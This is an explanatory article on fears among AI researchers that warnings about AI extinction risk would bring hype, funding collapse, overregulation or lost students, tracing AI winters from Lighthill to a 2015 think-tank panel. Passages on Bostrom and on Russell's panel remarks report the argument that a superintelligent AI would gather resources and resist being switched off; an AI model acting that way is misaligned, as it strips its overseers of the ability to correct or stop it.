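# Fears among AI researchers that talk of AI risk would bring backlash, overregulation or another AI winter

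## What is an AI winter, and who began warning about AI risk in 2014?

In 2014 and 2015 several famous people, including the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk, said publicly that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could end humanity. Some AI researchers were more afraid of these statements than of AI itself. They thought talk of catastrophe would persuade people that AI was far more powerful than it was, frighten voters and legislators, and eventually cost the field its funding. The field had lost its funding before, and researchers called such a loss an AI winter.

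An AI winter is a period of years when funding for AI research and interest in it fall sharply. Wikipedia's *AI winter* lists two major ones, roughly 1974 to 1980 and 1987 to 2000, and several smaller slumps around them. Superintelligence means an AI system far more capable than humans in nearly every intellectual task. Existential risk from AI is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. The best-known public warnings of 2014 described a possible catastrophe in which somebody builds a superintelligence whose aims differ from those of its makers, and people lose control of what happens next.

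Whether such warnings could bring on another winter depends a good deal on what brought on the earlier ones.

### Early promises

The field took its name from a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, for which the Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500. Soon afterwards, two of the field's founders, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, told a meeting of operations researchers that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music. The mathematician Richard Bellman complained that this was "not scientific writing". Garvey (2018), in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats*, treats such predictions as promises and argues that they helped win over ARPA (later DARPA), the research agency set up by the US Department of Defense in 1958. From 1962, ARPA paid for most American AI research. According to the National Academies' *Developments in Artificial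 Intelligence* (1999), one project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) spent about a third of its $2.3 million a year on AI, with few specific objectives.

Machine translation was the first part of the field to lose its support. The US government had wanted a quick way to translate Russian documents into English in bulk, but in 1966 an official committee reported that machines were slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translators. Public funding stopped after about $20 million had been spent.

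### The Lighthill report

Britain's Science Research Council, which paid for much university science, was receiving more and more applications for AI work, and the AI researchers at Edinburgh wanted an expensive American computer. The council's chairman asked Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician with no background in AI, for an outsider's opinion. After two months of reading and correspondence, Lighthill submitted a survey in 1972. The council printed it the next year with replies from other scientists, in a volume now called the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

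Lighthill sorted AI into three kinds of work. Category A was advanced automation, such as reading printed characters or working out chemical structures. Category C was the use of computers to model the brain and nervous system. He allowed that both had produced respectable results, though fewer than people had hoped. Category B, the "bridge" between them, which he also called building robots, was work on general-purpose programs that could see, plan, talk and solve everyday problems. He found almost nothing to praise in it, and his main technical reason was the combinatorial explosion. As a program's store of knowledge grows, the number of ways to combine the items in it grows explosively, so a method that works for a few coloured blocks on a table cannot simply be extended to the wider world. Lighthill argued that the successful programs worked because people had put a great deal of detailed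 human knowledge into them. The best chess programs of the day played at the level of good English club amateurs.

Lighthill also complained about the predictions. In 1972, scientists he called able and respected had written to him that machines might reach human-scale intelligence in the 1980s and exceed it by 2000. (His list of people consulted includes the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 had described an "ultraintelligent machine" able to design machines better than itself.) Lighthill showed no alarm at this forecast and grouped it with earlier ones that had failed.

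As a result, money for basic AI research in Britain quickly dried up, the Royal Society's archivist Jon Bushell wrote in 2025. Large sums did not return until 1983, when the government started the Alvey programme.

It is unclear how far the science itself decided the matter. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, concluded from Lighthill's papers that he judged AI by a principle he had held all his career, that the best research stays close to practical problems. Agar also found that the council had given Lighthill a preliminary steer, so the report was less independent than it looked. The historian Thomas Haigh goes further in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (2023), published in Communications of the ACM, and argues that the council wanted grounds for withdrawing money from one laboratory, Donald Michie's at Edinburgh. Its members were already quarrelling over administration and access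 to computers, and one of its leading figures, Christopher Longuet-Higgins, sided with Lighthill in the printed replies. Lighthill was still pleased with the outcome in 1982, when he wrote in a letter quoted by Agar that his report had helped AI at Edinburgh to flourish while Michie "moved to the sidelines".

### American money in the 1970s

The roboticist Hans Moravec recalled that American researchers who had promised ARPA too much felt unable to promise less in their next proposal, so they promised more. By his account, people at the agency then decided to teach some of them a lesson by cutting contracts worth $2 million a year to almost nothing. A large ARPA programme on understanding continuous speech began in 1971 with $3 million a year for five years and the prospect of five more. Its best system may have met the original targets, but nobody had agreed in advance how to test the systems.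 Some of the agency's managers concluded that the programme had failed, and it did not continue for the second five years.

Politics also played a part. During the Vietnam War, many Americans disliked the military's influence over university science, and Congress restricted the Department of Defense to research with a direct military use. The National Academies date this restriction, the Mansfield Amendment, to 1969, while Haigh dates the law that bound ARPA to 1973. Open-ended AI research easily lost funding under such a rule, although the rule wasn't aimed at AI.

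The cuts were less deep than the word "winter" suggests. According to the National Academies, funding for MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon did not "even diminish much", but the demand for interim reports and tangible results grew. After Lighthill's report and a similar American review, DARPA shifted funds away from robotics, which hurt the laboratories that had committed themselves to it. Haigh denies that there was a first winter. He found that the main American association of AI specialists had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by the middle of 1978, during what are usually called the darkest years. Membership figures measure interest, not grants. But a winter requires both to fall, so Britain fits the definition better than the United States, where interest was plainly rising.

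### The boom, and the panel of 1984

Funding for AI had returned by the early 1980s. Much of it went to expert systems, programs that apply rules drawn from interviews with human specialists. The standard example was XCON, which worked out how to configure computers for the Digital Equipment Corporation. The company boasted that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year.

Fear of Japan drove much of the public funding. In 1981 the Japanese government announced its Fifth Generation project to build a new kind of intelligent computer. Garvey puts the budget at $500 million and Wikipedia at $850 million. Edward Feigenbaum, the leading promoter of expert systems, praised the project in Tokyo, then toured American computer science departments at his own expense to warn against it. His 1983 book with the writer Pamela McCorduck presented the project as a threat to American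 power, and he later said the book had helped persuade congressional staff to support DARPA's Strategic Computing programme. DARPA committed $1 billion to the programme over ten years. US federal spending on AI research, including Strategic Computing, rose from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988.

In the middle of this boom, AI researchers first discussed an "AI winter" at one of their own conferences, the 1984 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) in Austin, Texas. Drew McDermott of Yale introduced a panel there called "The Dark Ages of AI". The transcript, which McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues (1985) published under the same title, begins with the "deep unease" he found among colleagues who had been in the field for more than a few years. They worried that expectations were too high and that this would "eventually result in disaster".

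McDermott then sketched a worst case. Within five years, Strategic Computing would have collapsed because its self-driving vehicles failed, the Fifth Generation would have gone nowhere, every start-up would have failed, and the large companies would have lost interest. "A big backlash" would follow, nobody could get money for anything connected with AI, and researchers would hurriedly rename their projects. He said some people called this condition the "AI Winter". He thought neither this scenario nor a milder version was very likely. His remedy was for researchers to discipline themselves and educate the public.

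The panellists disagreed about where the danger lay. Roger Schank, also of Yale, feared big business and thought the press and the general public were irrelevant. He said companies were staffing AI groups with people who had read one book on the subject, and that when those groups disappointed, company presidents would complain to the Secretary of Defense and the research money would go. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon, who had designed XCON, went through four kinds of false expectation and could not see why any of them should lead to lost funding. He thought people would get something useful, though less than they had dreamed of, and would become better informed. Ron Ohlander of DARPA, asked about the abandoned speech programme, said the chances of that happening again were "nil".

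M. Mitchell Waldrop, a journalist at *Science* magazine, also raised the public's fear of machines. He had just come from a seminar run by the writer Isaac Asimov, where people from many walks of life had tried to draw up a "human impact statement" for AI. He was struck that exaggerated fears went with the exaggerated hopes, and he described three. The first was the fear of a Big Brother who uses computers to spy and control. The second, which he called the "Frankenstein Anxiety", was the fear of being replaced and thrown out of work, not of machines turning on their makers. The third was the fear of becoming a cog in a vast machine, as in Chaplin's film *Modern Times*.

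Waldrop told the researchers that these fears were as strong as the overheated expectations, and that calling them neurotic was pointless. He argued that physicists had to think about arms control and chemists about toxic waste, so AI researchers could reasonably "get out in front of this Frankenstein issue". He did not want anyone crying "chicken little", and he thought reporters would have less need for sensational headlines if the field had something substantive to say. The speakers discussed disappointment as a way the field could lose its funding, but no one on the panel, including Waldrop, suggested that these fears might have the same effect.

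### The bust of the late 1980s

What happened next was close to McDermott's unlikely scenario. The market for Lisp machines, costly computers built to run the programming language that most American AI laboratories used, collapsed first, in 1987, after general-purpose workstations from Sun Microsystems and others caught up with them. According to Wikipedia, an industry worth half a billion dollars disappeared within a year. This was partly bad luck for AI, since Lisp machines had lost to cheaper computers. But the expert systems that ran on them were also disappointing their buyers. In *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM, 2024), Haigh explains that companies had bought software to replace scarce experts and then found that they needed new experts to maintain it. By 1989 Digital had 59 technical staff maintaining its systems, which few firms could afford.

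The US government followed at the end of 1987, when DARPA gave up its self-driving land vehicle, the flagship of Strategic Computing. The new head of DARPA's computing office dismissed expert systems as "clever programming" and cut AI severely, and in 1988 Strategic Computing stopped new spending on AI. General budget cuts under President Reagan contributed. The fall was narrow at first, and outside Strategic Computing, federal spending on AI research only went from $165 million in 1987 to $159 million in 1988. The Fifth Generation project ended in 1992 with its main goals unmet. The damage to AI's reputation lasted longer than any one budget decision. Between 1995 and 2010 no AI researcher won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, and in the mid-2000s many people who worked on AI still called it machine learning, informatics or something else, partly to get grants.

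Haigh regards this as the real AI winter, and senior researchers of 2014 had lived through it as students or young professors.

### Did fear of machines cause any of it?

In each bust, researchers or salesmen said that machines would soon do something, and paying customers were disappointed when the machines did not do it. The busts also had causes that had little to do with AI's merits, such as the politics of military research and the price of workstations. Fear of dangerous machines is hard to find among the causes. Lighthill mentions *Frankenstein*, but as a sign of how much people like robots. He wondered whether scientists felt bound to "minister to the public's general penchant" for them.

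Americans feared losing their jobs to intelligent machines before the funding cuts of the 1970s. A US government bibliography lists more than 800 publications on the effects of automation from 1956 to 1963, and President Johnson launched a national commission on the subject in 1964. ARPA's support for AI grew in the same years. Garvey writes that the alarm was fading by the late 1960s, as it became clear that the promised machines were not coming, and that the cuts came after that. It makes sense that fear and funding would rise and fall together, because both depend on people believing that the machines will work. The link was more direct in the 1980s, when Feigenbaum used a threat to raise money.

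IBM's early retreat from AI does point the other way. In the late 1950s its employees wrote celebrated programs that played chess and checkers. Wu Yi-Chieh, in NCCU's *Human Ambivalence Toward AI*, quotes McCorduck's history of the field, which describes how IBM's sales executives began to worry that customers would find the machines too threatening to buy. The company launched a campaign that portrayed the computer as a "quick moron" and wound down its AI projects, and an internal report of about 1960 strongly opposed broad support for AI. Researchers in 2014 feared something similar, that public alarm would lead to cuts in research. But the evidence from IBM is mixed, because shareholders had also demanded to know why it was wasting money on games. The case also concerns only one company, at a time when government support for the field was about to grow enormously.

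The history therefore gives good reason to worry about hype (claims about AI that go beyond the evidence) but only weak reason to worry about public fear of AI. It is a limited guide to 2014, though, because the earlier anxieties were mostly about jobs, privacy and Japan. No funder in those decades had to decide how to respond to celebrated scientists and businessmen who said that success in AI research might itself be catastrophic.

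### The warnings of 2014 and 2015

By 2014 AI was booming again, and technology companies were buying up researchers and start-ups. In 2012 a neural network, a program that learns from examples instead of following hand-written rules, had won a leading image-recognition contest with about half the errors of the runner-up. In the summer of 2014 Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, published *Superintelligence*. He argued that a machine might surpass human ability and then improve itself quickly. In his view, high intelligence would not by itself give the machine humane goals, and almost any goal would give it reasons to gather resources and resist being switched off. He gave no firm date. The idea went back at least to Good's 1965 paper, but Bostrom developed it at book length, and the book sold well.

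Others took the subject to a much larger audience. In May 2014 Hawking and three other scientists, one of them the AI researcher Stuart Russell, wrote in the *Independent* that it might be a grave mistake to dismiss superintelligent machines as science fiction. In August Musk recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter and added that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. At MIT in October, he compared building it to "summoning the demon". Hawking told the BBC in December that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, wrote in January 2015 that he too was concerned about superintelligence and did not understand why some people were not. Critics often pointed out that Hawking, Musk and Gates were not AI researchers.

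Two open letters followed, both from the Future of Life Institute, a small organisation founded in 2014 to reduce risks from powerful technologies. The first, a mild one, came out in January 2015 after a conference in Puerto Rico. It described AI's potential benefits as huge, possibly including the end of disease and poverty, and called for more research on making AI systems "robust and beneficial" while avoiding pitfalls. It did not mention extinction or call for a slowdown. Many leading AI researchers signed it, along with Hawking and Musk.

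The institute released the second letter in July 2015 at an AI conference in Buenos Aires. The letter called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons that select and attack targets without meaningful human control, and said such weapons were a matter of years away. It did not discuss superintelligence. It argued that most AI researchers did not want to build these weapons, and warned that if others did, the public might turn against AI as a whole and lose its benefits. So both the people who signed warnings about AI and the people who deplored such warnings feared a public backlash.

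Press reports often merged the two letters and mixed them with Musk's warning about a demon and Hawking's about the end of the human race. A researcher who had signed a request for more safety research in January could appear by August in a story about killer robots, illustrated with a picture from the *Terminator* films. Early in 2016, a Washington think tank gave its annual mock prize for enemies of technology to the "alarmists" behind the talk of an AI apocalypse.

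## How were risk warnings supposed to damage AI research, and who said so?

Critics of the risk warnings, meaning public statements that advanced AI could cause catastrophe, feared four kinds of damage. The warnings might add to the hype and so help bring on another AI winter, or frighten governments into cutting research funding. They might also lead legislators to restrict a technology they did not understand, or discourage young people from working on it. Any one of these predictions could come true without the others, though critics often did not distinguish between them. Several of the researchers whom journalists quoted in 2015 as opposing Musk and Hawking made none of these predictions.

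### Hype, then disappointment

The argument from hype goes roughly like this:

1. Famous people warn that AI could end humanity.
2. The public concludes that very powerful AI must be close, since nobody would make such a fuss about a program that can only sort photographs.
3. Investors and governments spend more on AI and expect more in return.
4. The machines fall short of what people expected.
5. The funders feel misled and pull out, and good research loses its money along with the bad.

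The last three steps have a precedent in what happened to expert systems in the 1980s, but the first two are new. In earlier booms the exaggeration came mostly from people who promised benefits, while here warnings would have to raise expectations in the same way. They might, because somebody who hears that AI is potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons concludes, rightly or wrongly, that AI is very powerful. But the listener would also have to conclude that it will be powerful soon, which Bostrom, for one, had not claimed. The argument also works only if the machines fall short, because if they do roughly what people expected, there is no disappointment and no reason to withdraw the money.

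Even disappointment with a technology may not end support for research on it. Sam Work's master's dissertation at University College London, *Corporate Disruption in the Science of Machine Learning* (2016), cites case studies of other technologies in which disappointment in one place, such as society at large, did not necessarily cause research groups to lose support.

*A brief history of AI* (2021), a review of how to prevent another winter, comes closest to making the whole argument. It attributes some of the exaggeration about AI to hype and fear about human-level intelligence, and treats that exaggeration as a reason to worry about a new winter. It also blames researchers for overconfident predictions and for papers that confuse speculation with explanation, and businesses for misusing terms such as "deep learning". Most of the causes it lists other than fear are within the field's own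 control.

Yann LeCun, then in charge of AI research at Facebook, described the later steps, from hype to an AI winter, in a 2015 interview with the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. The interviewer, Lee Gomes, asked for his least favourite definition of deep learning, the kind of machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers, and LeCun picked "It works just like the brain." According to the extracts in Rough Type's *Brains, real and metaphorical*, he said that this comparison gave the technique "a bit of the aura of magic" and led to hype, and that AI had gone through several winters "because people claimed things they couldn't deliver". He was complaining about flattering descriptions of his own technique, not about risk warnings. When Gomes asked about the Singularity, the idea that technological progress will soon become explosively fast, LeCun gave the futurist Ray Kurzweil,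 an optimist who looks forward to it, as an example of somebody who hypes it.

Popular Science's *Another AI winter could usher in a dark period for artificial intelligence* quoted the same remark in 2018, in an article where the overselling was mostly about self-driving cars. Musk had said in 2015 that a fully autonomous car would be on the road in 2018. If LeCun was right about what causes AI winters, Musk's promises about cars were doing more to bring one on than his warnings about the dangers of AI.

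Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning at the University of Montreal, also complained about hype. In January 2016 Knight (2016), in *Will Machines Eliminate Us?*, asked him whether people should worry about how quickly AI was advancing. Bengio replied that some people were "grossly overestimating the progress that has been made". He blamed journalists who like stories about a lone genius in a garage, and companies that want to announce that AI is almost here. He also denied that a program could rapidly improve itself, because machine learning was a slow process of acquiring information from millions of examples. As a test of real understanding he suggested reading a paragraph and answering any question about it, which he thought was still far off. (Chatbots now do this routinely.)

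Bengio did not mention AI winters or funding in the interview. When Knight asked whether it was still important to think about the eventual consequences of AI, Bengio answered, "Absolutely. We ought to be talking about these things." He was more worried about military uses, manipulative advertising and lost jobs than about computers taking over. But according to the line under the headline, people who feared dangerously intelligent machines misunderstood computer science, which made Bengio sound more hostile to the discussion than he was. In the comments on V_V's 2016 LessWrong post, *Yoshua Bengio on AI progress, hype and risks*, a doctoral student in Bengio's laboratory wrote that Bengio, LeCun and Andrew Ng had all become more receptive to existential risk.

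The most famous remark of the period came from Ng, the chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, who had taught machine learning at Stanford. In 2015, in Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he compared preventing AI from turning evil to fighting overpopulation on Mars. Critics of the warnings have repeated the line ever since. Ng thought evil AI might be hundreds or thousands of years away, so he did not know how anyone could work on it productively now. He did not suggest with this comparison that worrying about evil AI would harm AI research.

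He came closer to the hype argument that September in a Fortune interview, *Baidu's chief scientist explains why computers won't take over the world* (Harris, 2015). Ng called the "evil killer robots and super-intelligence hype" overblown. He said almost all the economic value of AI came from supervised learning, in which a program learns from labelled examples to match an input, such as an email, with an output, such as "spam". Harris then asked when people would start taking AI for granted. Ng referred to the Gartner hype cycle, a consultancy's chart on which expectations of a new technology peak, fall into a "trough of disillusionment" and then partly recover. He guessed that AI was just passing the top, and that "the peak of fears about AI super-intelligence was maybe the peak".

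Ng counted the fears as hype, which LeCun and Bengio had not clearly done. He said only that he would love a future with less hype and more attention to making progress. Gartner's chart shows a trough after the hype, but Ng did not predict one, so readers would have to infer a collapse of funding themselves.

### Fear, then cuts

Warnings could also bring on a winter more directly. If voters and officials believed them, decided that AI research was dangerous and demanded less of it, funding agencies could cut their grants. This would cause a winter only if people feared AI more than they were attracted by its profits or worried about falling behind other countries, and if governments controlled enough of the money for their cuts to matter. The second condition was already doubtful by 2016, when a researcher in industry told Work that corporate spending far exceeded even what the military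 was likely to put in. A frightened legislature could have badly hurt university laboratories without causing a winter, because companies would have continued their research.

Both arguments end with researchers short of money, but the hype argument says warnings first bring AI too much money, while the fear argument says they leave it with too little from the start. The two cannot both describe the same funder at the same time, although a nervous parliament could cut grants in a year when investors were putting large sums into AI.

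The fear argument is also easier to check than the hype argument. If spending rises for years after the warnings, that counts against the fear argument, but supporters of the hype argument can always answer that the crash is still to come. To be worth much as a prediction, the hype argument needs a date for the crash, or at least a limit on how long a boom can last before it counts as evidence against the argument. None of the statements from 2015 included either.

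The earlier winters fit the hype argument far better, because they owed much more to disappointment than to fear. However, according to *NLP Meets the World* (2025), the computer scientist James Hendler counted three conditions that together produced the winter of the 1980s, and the first was a fall in American government funding during the 1970s. So a shortage of public money can help cause a winter years later, even with a boom in between, but nobody has shown that fear of AI caused that shortage.

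It is hard to find an AI researcher who stated the fear of cuts plainly. Ng came closest in *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A*, a Quora answer that he wrote while at Baidu and that HuffPost republished. He wrote that the fear of "evil killer AI" was already leading policymakers "to misallocate resources to address a phantom". He was complaining about where money goes, and he wanted leaders to think about the jobs that AI would destroy. In 2017 he told an audience at Stanford that hype about evil AI was serving to whitewash that problem (Lynch, 2017). A government could follow or ignore his advice without changing its research budget. Robert Atkinson, the head of the Washington think tank that awarded the mock prize, did state the fear of cuts plainly, but he was not an AI researcher.

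The other researchers who answered Musk and Hawking in early 2015 mostly argued that the danger was not real, or not near. Sherman (2015), in *Many scientists dismiss the fear of robots*, collected the views of five sceptics for Fortune. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft did not believe that people would lose control of AI. Michael Littman of Brown University called predictions of computers suddenly turning on their makers "simply not realistic", and worried instead about trading programs crashing the economy and power grids overreacting to fluctuations. None of the five mentioned research funding or regulation. For Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015), a journalist asked LeCun, Bengio and the founders of the start-up Vicarious about superintelligence, and concluded that they did not expect it to arrive without warning.

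### Licences and school students

The other two kinds of damage can happen without an AI winter. Even if AI research keeps its funding, bad rules could restrict who may work on it, or talented people could choose other careers.

The argument about rules is that legislators who hear that AI may cause extinction, and cannot judge whether this is plausible, will write rules for imagined machines and apply them to existing ones. Large companies can afford to comply but small ones and volunteers cannot, so research slows and fewer firms control it. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (2024) describes how legislators could be misled in this way. Hype can stop policymakers from questioning the futures that others have imagined for them, especially when it presents AI as both immensely powerful and beyond human understanding. However, the paper is about hype in general, and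 the same confusion could equally lead legislators to regulate too little.

Ng made the argument outright in his newsletter, The Batch, on 25 October 2023. By then ChatGPT had been public for almost a year and several governments were considering rules for AI. Ng begins the letter, *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm*, by saying that he sought out people who worried that AI could cause human extinction and asked them how it might happen. They described a criminal or terrorist using AI to make a biological weapon, or an AI system wiping people out inadvertently, as people have done to other species. He found the arguments vague, and compared refuting them to proving that radio signals from Earth will never lead aliens here to destroy us.

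He wrote that some lobbyists for large companies were trying to persuade policymakers that AI was so dangerous that governments should require licences for large models. He thought licensing would dramatically slow innovation and impede open-source development, in which anybody may download a model and adapt it. He was blunter when he spoke to the Australian Financial Review the same month. SiliconANGLE (2023) quotes him calling licensing a "massively, colossally dumb idea" that would "crush innovation", though he also said he favoured "thoughtful regulation".

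Ng made a prediction about rules and an accusation about motives. He suspected some large firms of spreading fear to avoid competing with open source, which would be an attempt at regulatory capture, meaning getting rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. He also thought the fear brought attention and speaking fees to individuals, donations to non-profit organisations, and campaign contributions to politicians. Yet he granted that many worried people were sincere, and his prediction does not depend on the accusation. Proof of selfish motives would not show that a licensing scheme was clumsy, and a clumsy scheme would hurt small developers just as much if everyone who had asked for it was honest.

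The claim about young people comes from the same letter. High-school students taking courses designed by Kira Learning, a company in which Ng's investment fund had a stake, had said they were apprehensive about AI because they had heard it might lead to human extinction and did not want to be part of that. Ng asked whether "we" were scaring students away from careers that would be good for them and for society. The summary above the letter turned this question into a statement that the worry "is scaring away young people from the field".

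This is weak evidence, because Ng did not say how many students had spoken this way or whether any had changed their plans, and all of them were already taking a course. Some students may choose AI because they have heard it is dangerous and want to make it safer. The warnings would harm the field as a whole only if they drove away more people than they and the boom attracted. There was no sign of that in 2016, two years after the first famous warnings. One academic told Work that universities might not have enough supervisors for the influx of students.

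Ng returned to the theme a year later in The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*, and both he and LeCun did so again in 2026. Of the statements Ng, LeCun and Bengio made between 2015 and 2023, only Ng's from October 2023 say outright that warnings of extinction damage AI as a field. Readers have to add that claim themselves to LeCun's remark about winters, Bengio's about overestimated progress and Ng's about Mars. In his remark about misallocated resources, Ng blamed the warnings for a different harm.

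### How many researchers shared the fear?

No survey seems to have asked AI researchers whether risk warnings would cost them funding, provoke bad laws or drive away students, so nobody can say how common these fears were. Several surveys did ask similar questions.

Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, surveyed people who work on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. They asked whether respondents expected an "NLP winter", in which funding and jobs would fall by at least half from their peak, within ten years and within thirty. A separate question asked whether AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as an all-out nuclear war. The survey did not connect the two questions, so respondents who expected a winter might have been thinking of disappointing products, a recession or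 anything else. Of the 480 people who completed the survey, 327 belonged to its target group of recently published authors, and they made up about 5% of that group.

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, which hosted the "Dark Ages" panel in 1984 under an earlier name, asked researchers about hype for a 2025 report. According to AIhub's *Report on the Future of AI Research* (2025), 475 researchers responded. About a third of them (roughly 170) chose to answer the questions for a chapter on public perceptions, which the roboticist Rodney Brooks chaired. According to Brooks's *AI Perception vs. Reality*, 79% of this group disagreed that the current perception of AI's abilities matched reality. The next question was how the mismatch was hindering research, which presupposed that it was. In response, 74% said that hype was driving the direction of research, 12% that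 theoretical work was suffering, and 4% that fewer students were interested in academic research.

These researchers were mostly complaining about the effects of a boom, when fashionable topics get plenty of money. The survey did not ask whether the false impression came from companies' promises or from warnings of catastrophe. Even the 4% were talking about academic research, and a student who goes straight to a well-paid job at an AI company has not been scared away from AI.

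Other surveys measured researchers' views of the danger itself. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a majority of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that 43% of its respondents thought people generally overstated the catastrophic risks, while 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about them. At least a fifth must have agreed with both statements, so a researcher who finds the warnings exaggerated does not necessarily want colleagues to ignore the subject. Nor does the 43% measure how many feared the warnings' effects. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), based on a 2019 survey of 524 machine learning researchers, also covers related subjects, namely trust and the governance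 of AI.

In the summer of 2016, Work interviewed twelve machine learning researchers in the United States, Canada and Britain, mostly about the movement of staff from universities to companies. Most assumed that the boom would pass and that people would drift back to universities. Only one, an older academic, sounded worried about the crash, remembering how "uncomfortable and difficult" the last one had been and wondering how to "soften the landing on the other side". The twelve recommended one another for interview and are too few to represent the field. But Work also traces researchers' public attacks on hype back to at least the 1980s, and connects them with the fear that high expectations among funders lead to disappointment and then to winters. Dislike of hype was therefore an old professional habit by 2014, and researchers who shared it could easily object to Musk's talk of a demon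 on the same grounds, whether or not they expected cuts to their grants.

### Criti-hype

In 2021 Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, used the name "criti-hype" for criticism that magnifies the powers of the thing it attacks. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024) explains the term as criticism that both needs and feeds the hype about a technology. The critic starts from the seller's claims about what the product can do, then repeats them to a new audience as a threat.

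The paper applies the idea to emotion AI, software that supposedly detects people's feelings. A critic who warns that such software will manipulate the emotions of whole populations accepts that it works. Early drafts of the European Union's AI Act focused on mass manipulation, which would have left people unprotected when employers used the same unreliable software in hiring. Campaigners later got the drafters to focus on harms that were actually occurring. The complaint here is that exaggerated criticism leads to rules that miss the real problem, whereas Ng's concern was overly heavy regulation.

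Vinsel discussed the idea in connection with AI extinction on a 2023 podcast, Motherboard's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*. New Lines Magazine's *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin* makes a similar case without using his word. It says that grand promises and warnings of an AI apocalypse both kept Musk and the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried in the press, though it concedes that they might have believed what they said. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) treats talk of existential risk as part of the hype about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human abilities. It argues that such talk draws attention and resources away from current problems and strengthens calls for unregulated progress. Ng expected the same talk to lead to licensing, so people who agree that the warnings are hype can reach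 opposite conclusions about whether they push governments toward regulation or away from it.

The term fits some of the warnings of 2014 and 2015 better than others. Musk's comparison of AI to nuclear weapons probably fed the hype by making AI sound more powerful to people who knew nothing else about it. But Bostrom was reasoning about a hypothetical machine, so his argument did not depend on companies' claims about their products. In any case, LeCun at Facebook and Ng at Baidu were telling reporters how limited their systems were. The charge became more plausible in 2023, when the heads of several leading AI companies warned of extinction from AI while selling it.

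Criti-hype is of limited use as an argument against the warnings, for two reasons. The term means exaggeration by definition, so a critic needs separate evidence that a warning overstates what AI will be able to do before applying it. Feeding hype is also only the start of the argument about winters. If AI goes on to do most of what the warnings implied it could, the fourth step of that argument fails, and funders have no reason to feel cheated.

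## What happened in the "Luddite" dispute of 2015?

Robert Atkinson made the plainest public statement that risk warnings would cause AI research to lose its funding. Atkinson, a policy advocate trained in city and regional planning, was the founder and president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that argues for government policies that promote new technology. In June 2015 he debated the warnings with four people who worked on AI. In December, ITIF nominated the "alarmists" for its mock prize, named after the Luddites, the English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s.

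### The panel in June

ITIF's *Are Super Intelligent Computers Really A Threat to Humanity?* (2015), the invitation to a public discussion on 30 June, presented both the fears of Musk and Gates and the view that such fears were "merely hyperbolic nonsense" and bad for technological progress. The panelists were Atkinson; Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, co-author of the standard AI textbook; Nate Soares, the new executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how to make superintelligence safe; Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech; and Manuela Veloso, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who worked on service robots.

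Three of these four had ties to the Future of Life Institute, which had published the open letter on safety research in January and was now awarding grants, mostly with Musk's money. Russell sat on its board, and both he and Veloso held grants from it, as Krakovna noted in *ITIF panel on superintelligence with Russell and Soares* (2015). Soares's organisation had received $250,000, according to Bensinger's *July 2015 Newsletter* (2015). The grants do not seem to have determined anyone's opinion, since Veloso was the least worried of the four.

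Atkinson suggested that the danger was limited because nobody could design a robot with intentions. Russell replied that intentions were unnecessary. *Robot apocalypse unlikely, but researchers need to understand AI risks* (IDG News Service, 2015) reports his argument that people will have a problem if a system takes in more information than they can, looks further ahead, and has goals that don't exactly match theirs. They cannot easily avoid this by choosing better goals, because they do not know how to write down what they value. Russell compared them to King Midas, who got what he asked for and regretted it. Switching the machine off might not work either, because a superintelligent system would know that this was one of the biggest risks to it. He thought researchers were hoping to "run out of gas before we run off the cliff".

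Soares guessed that superhuman AI would arrive in five to 150 years. He said he was not asking anyone to stop. According to FedScoop's *Is artificial intelligence a threat?*, he complained that the world spent billions of dollars a year on making machines more capable and very little on making them conform to human goals. He told the panel that even a five percent chance of human extinction would be "a huge frickin' deal". But he disliked the press coverage, and InsideSources quotes him as saying that he could hardly appear in a news article "without two pictures of the Terminator".

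Arkin was more worried about his colleagues than about superintelligence. "We are an arrogant crew," he said, and he thought society could not leave the matter to AI researchers and roboticists. After the discussion, he suggested to FedScoop that researchers applying to the National Science Foundation, which funds much American university science, should have to explain the social implications of their work. He wanted basic research to go ahead, and he did not want an ethics panel to judge the explanations or anyone to restrict research because of them.

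Veloso doubted that anybody would soon combine language, planning and other abilities in one machine. She pointed out that every technology carries some risk, even a hair dryer, and regretted the idea of limiting human innovation. She expected people to get used to robots by living with them, as visitors to her office already did when a robot showed them the way. But according to ITIF's *Will Super Intelligent Computers Become an Existential Threat to Humanity?*, she also asked for more research money to build protections into future AI.

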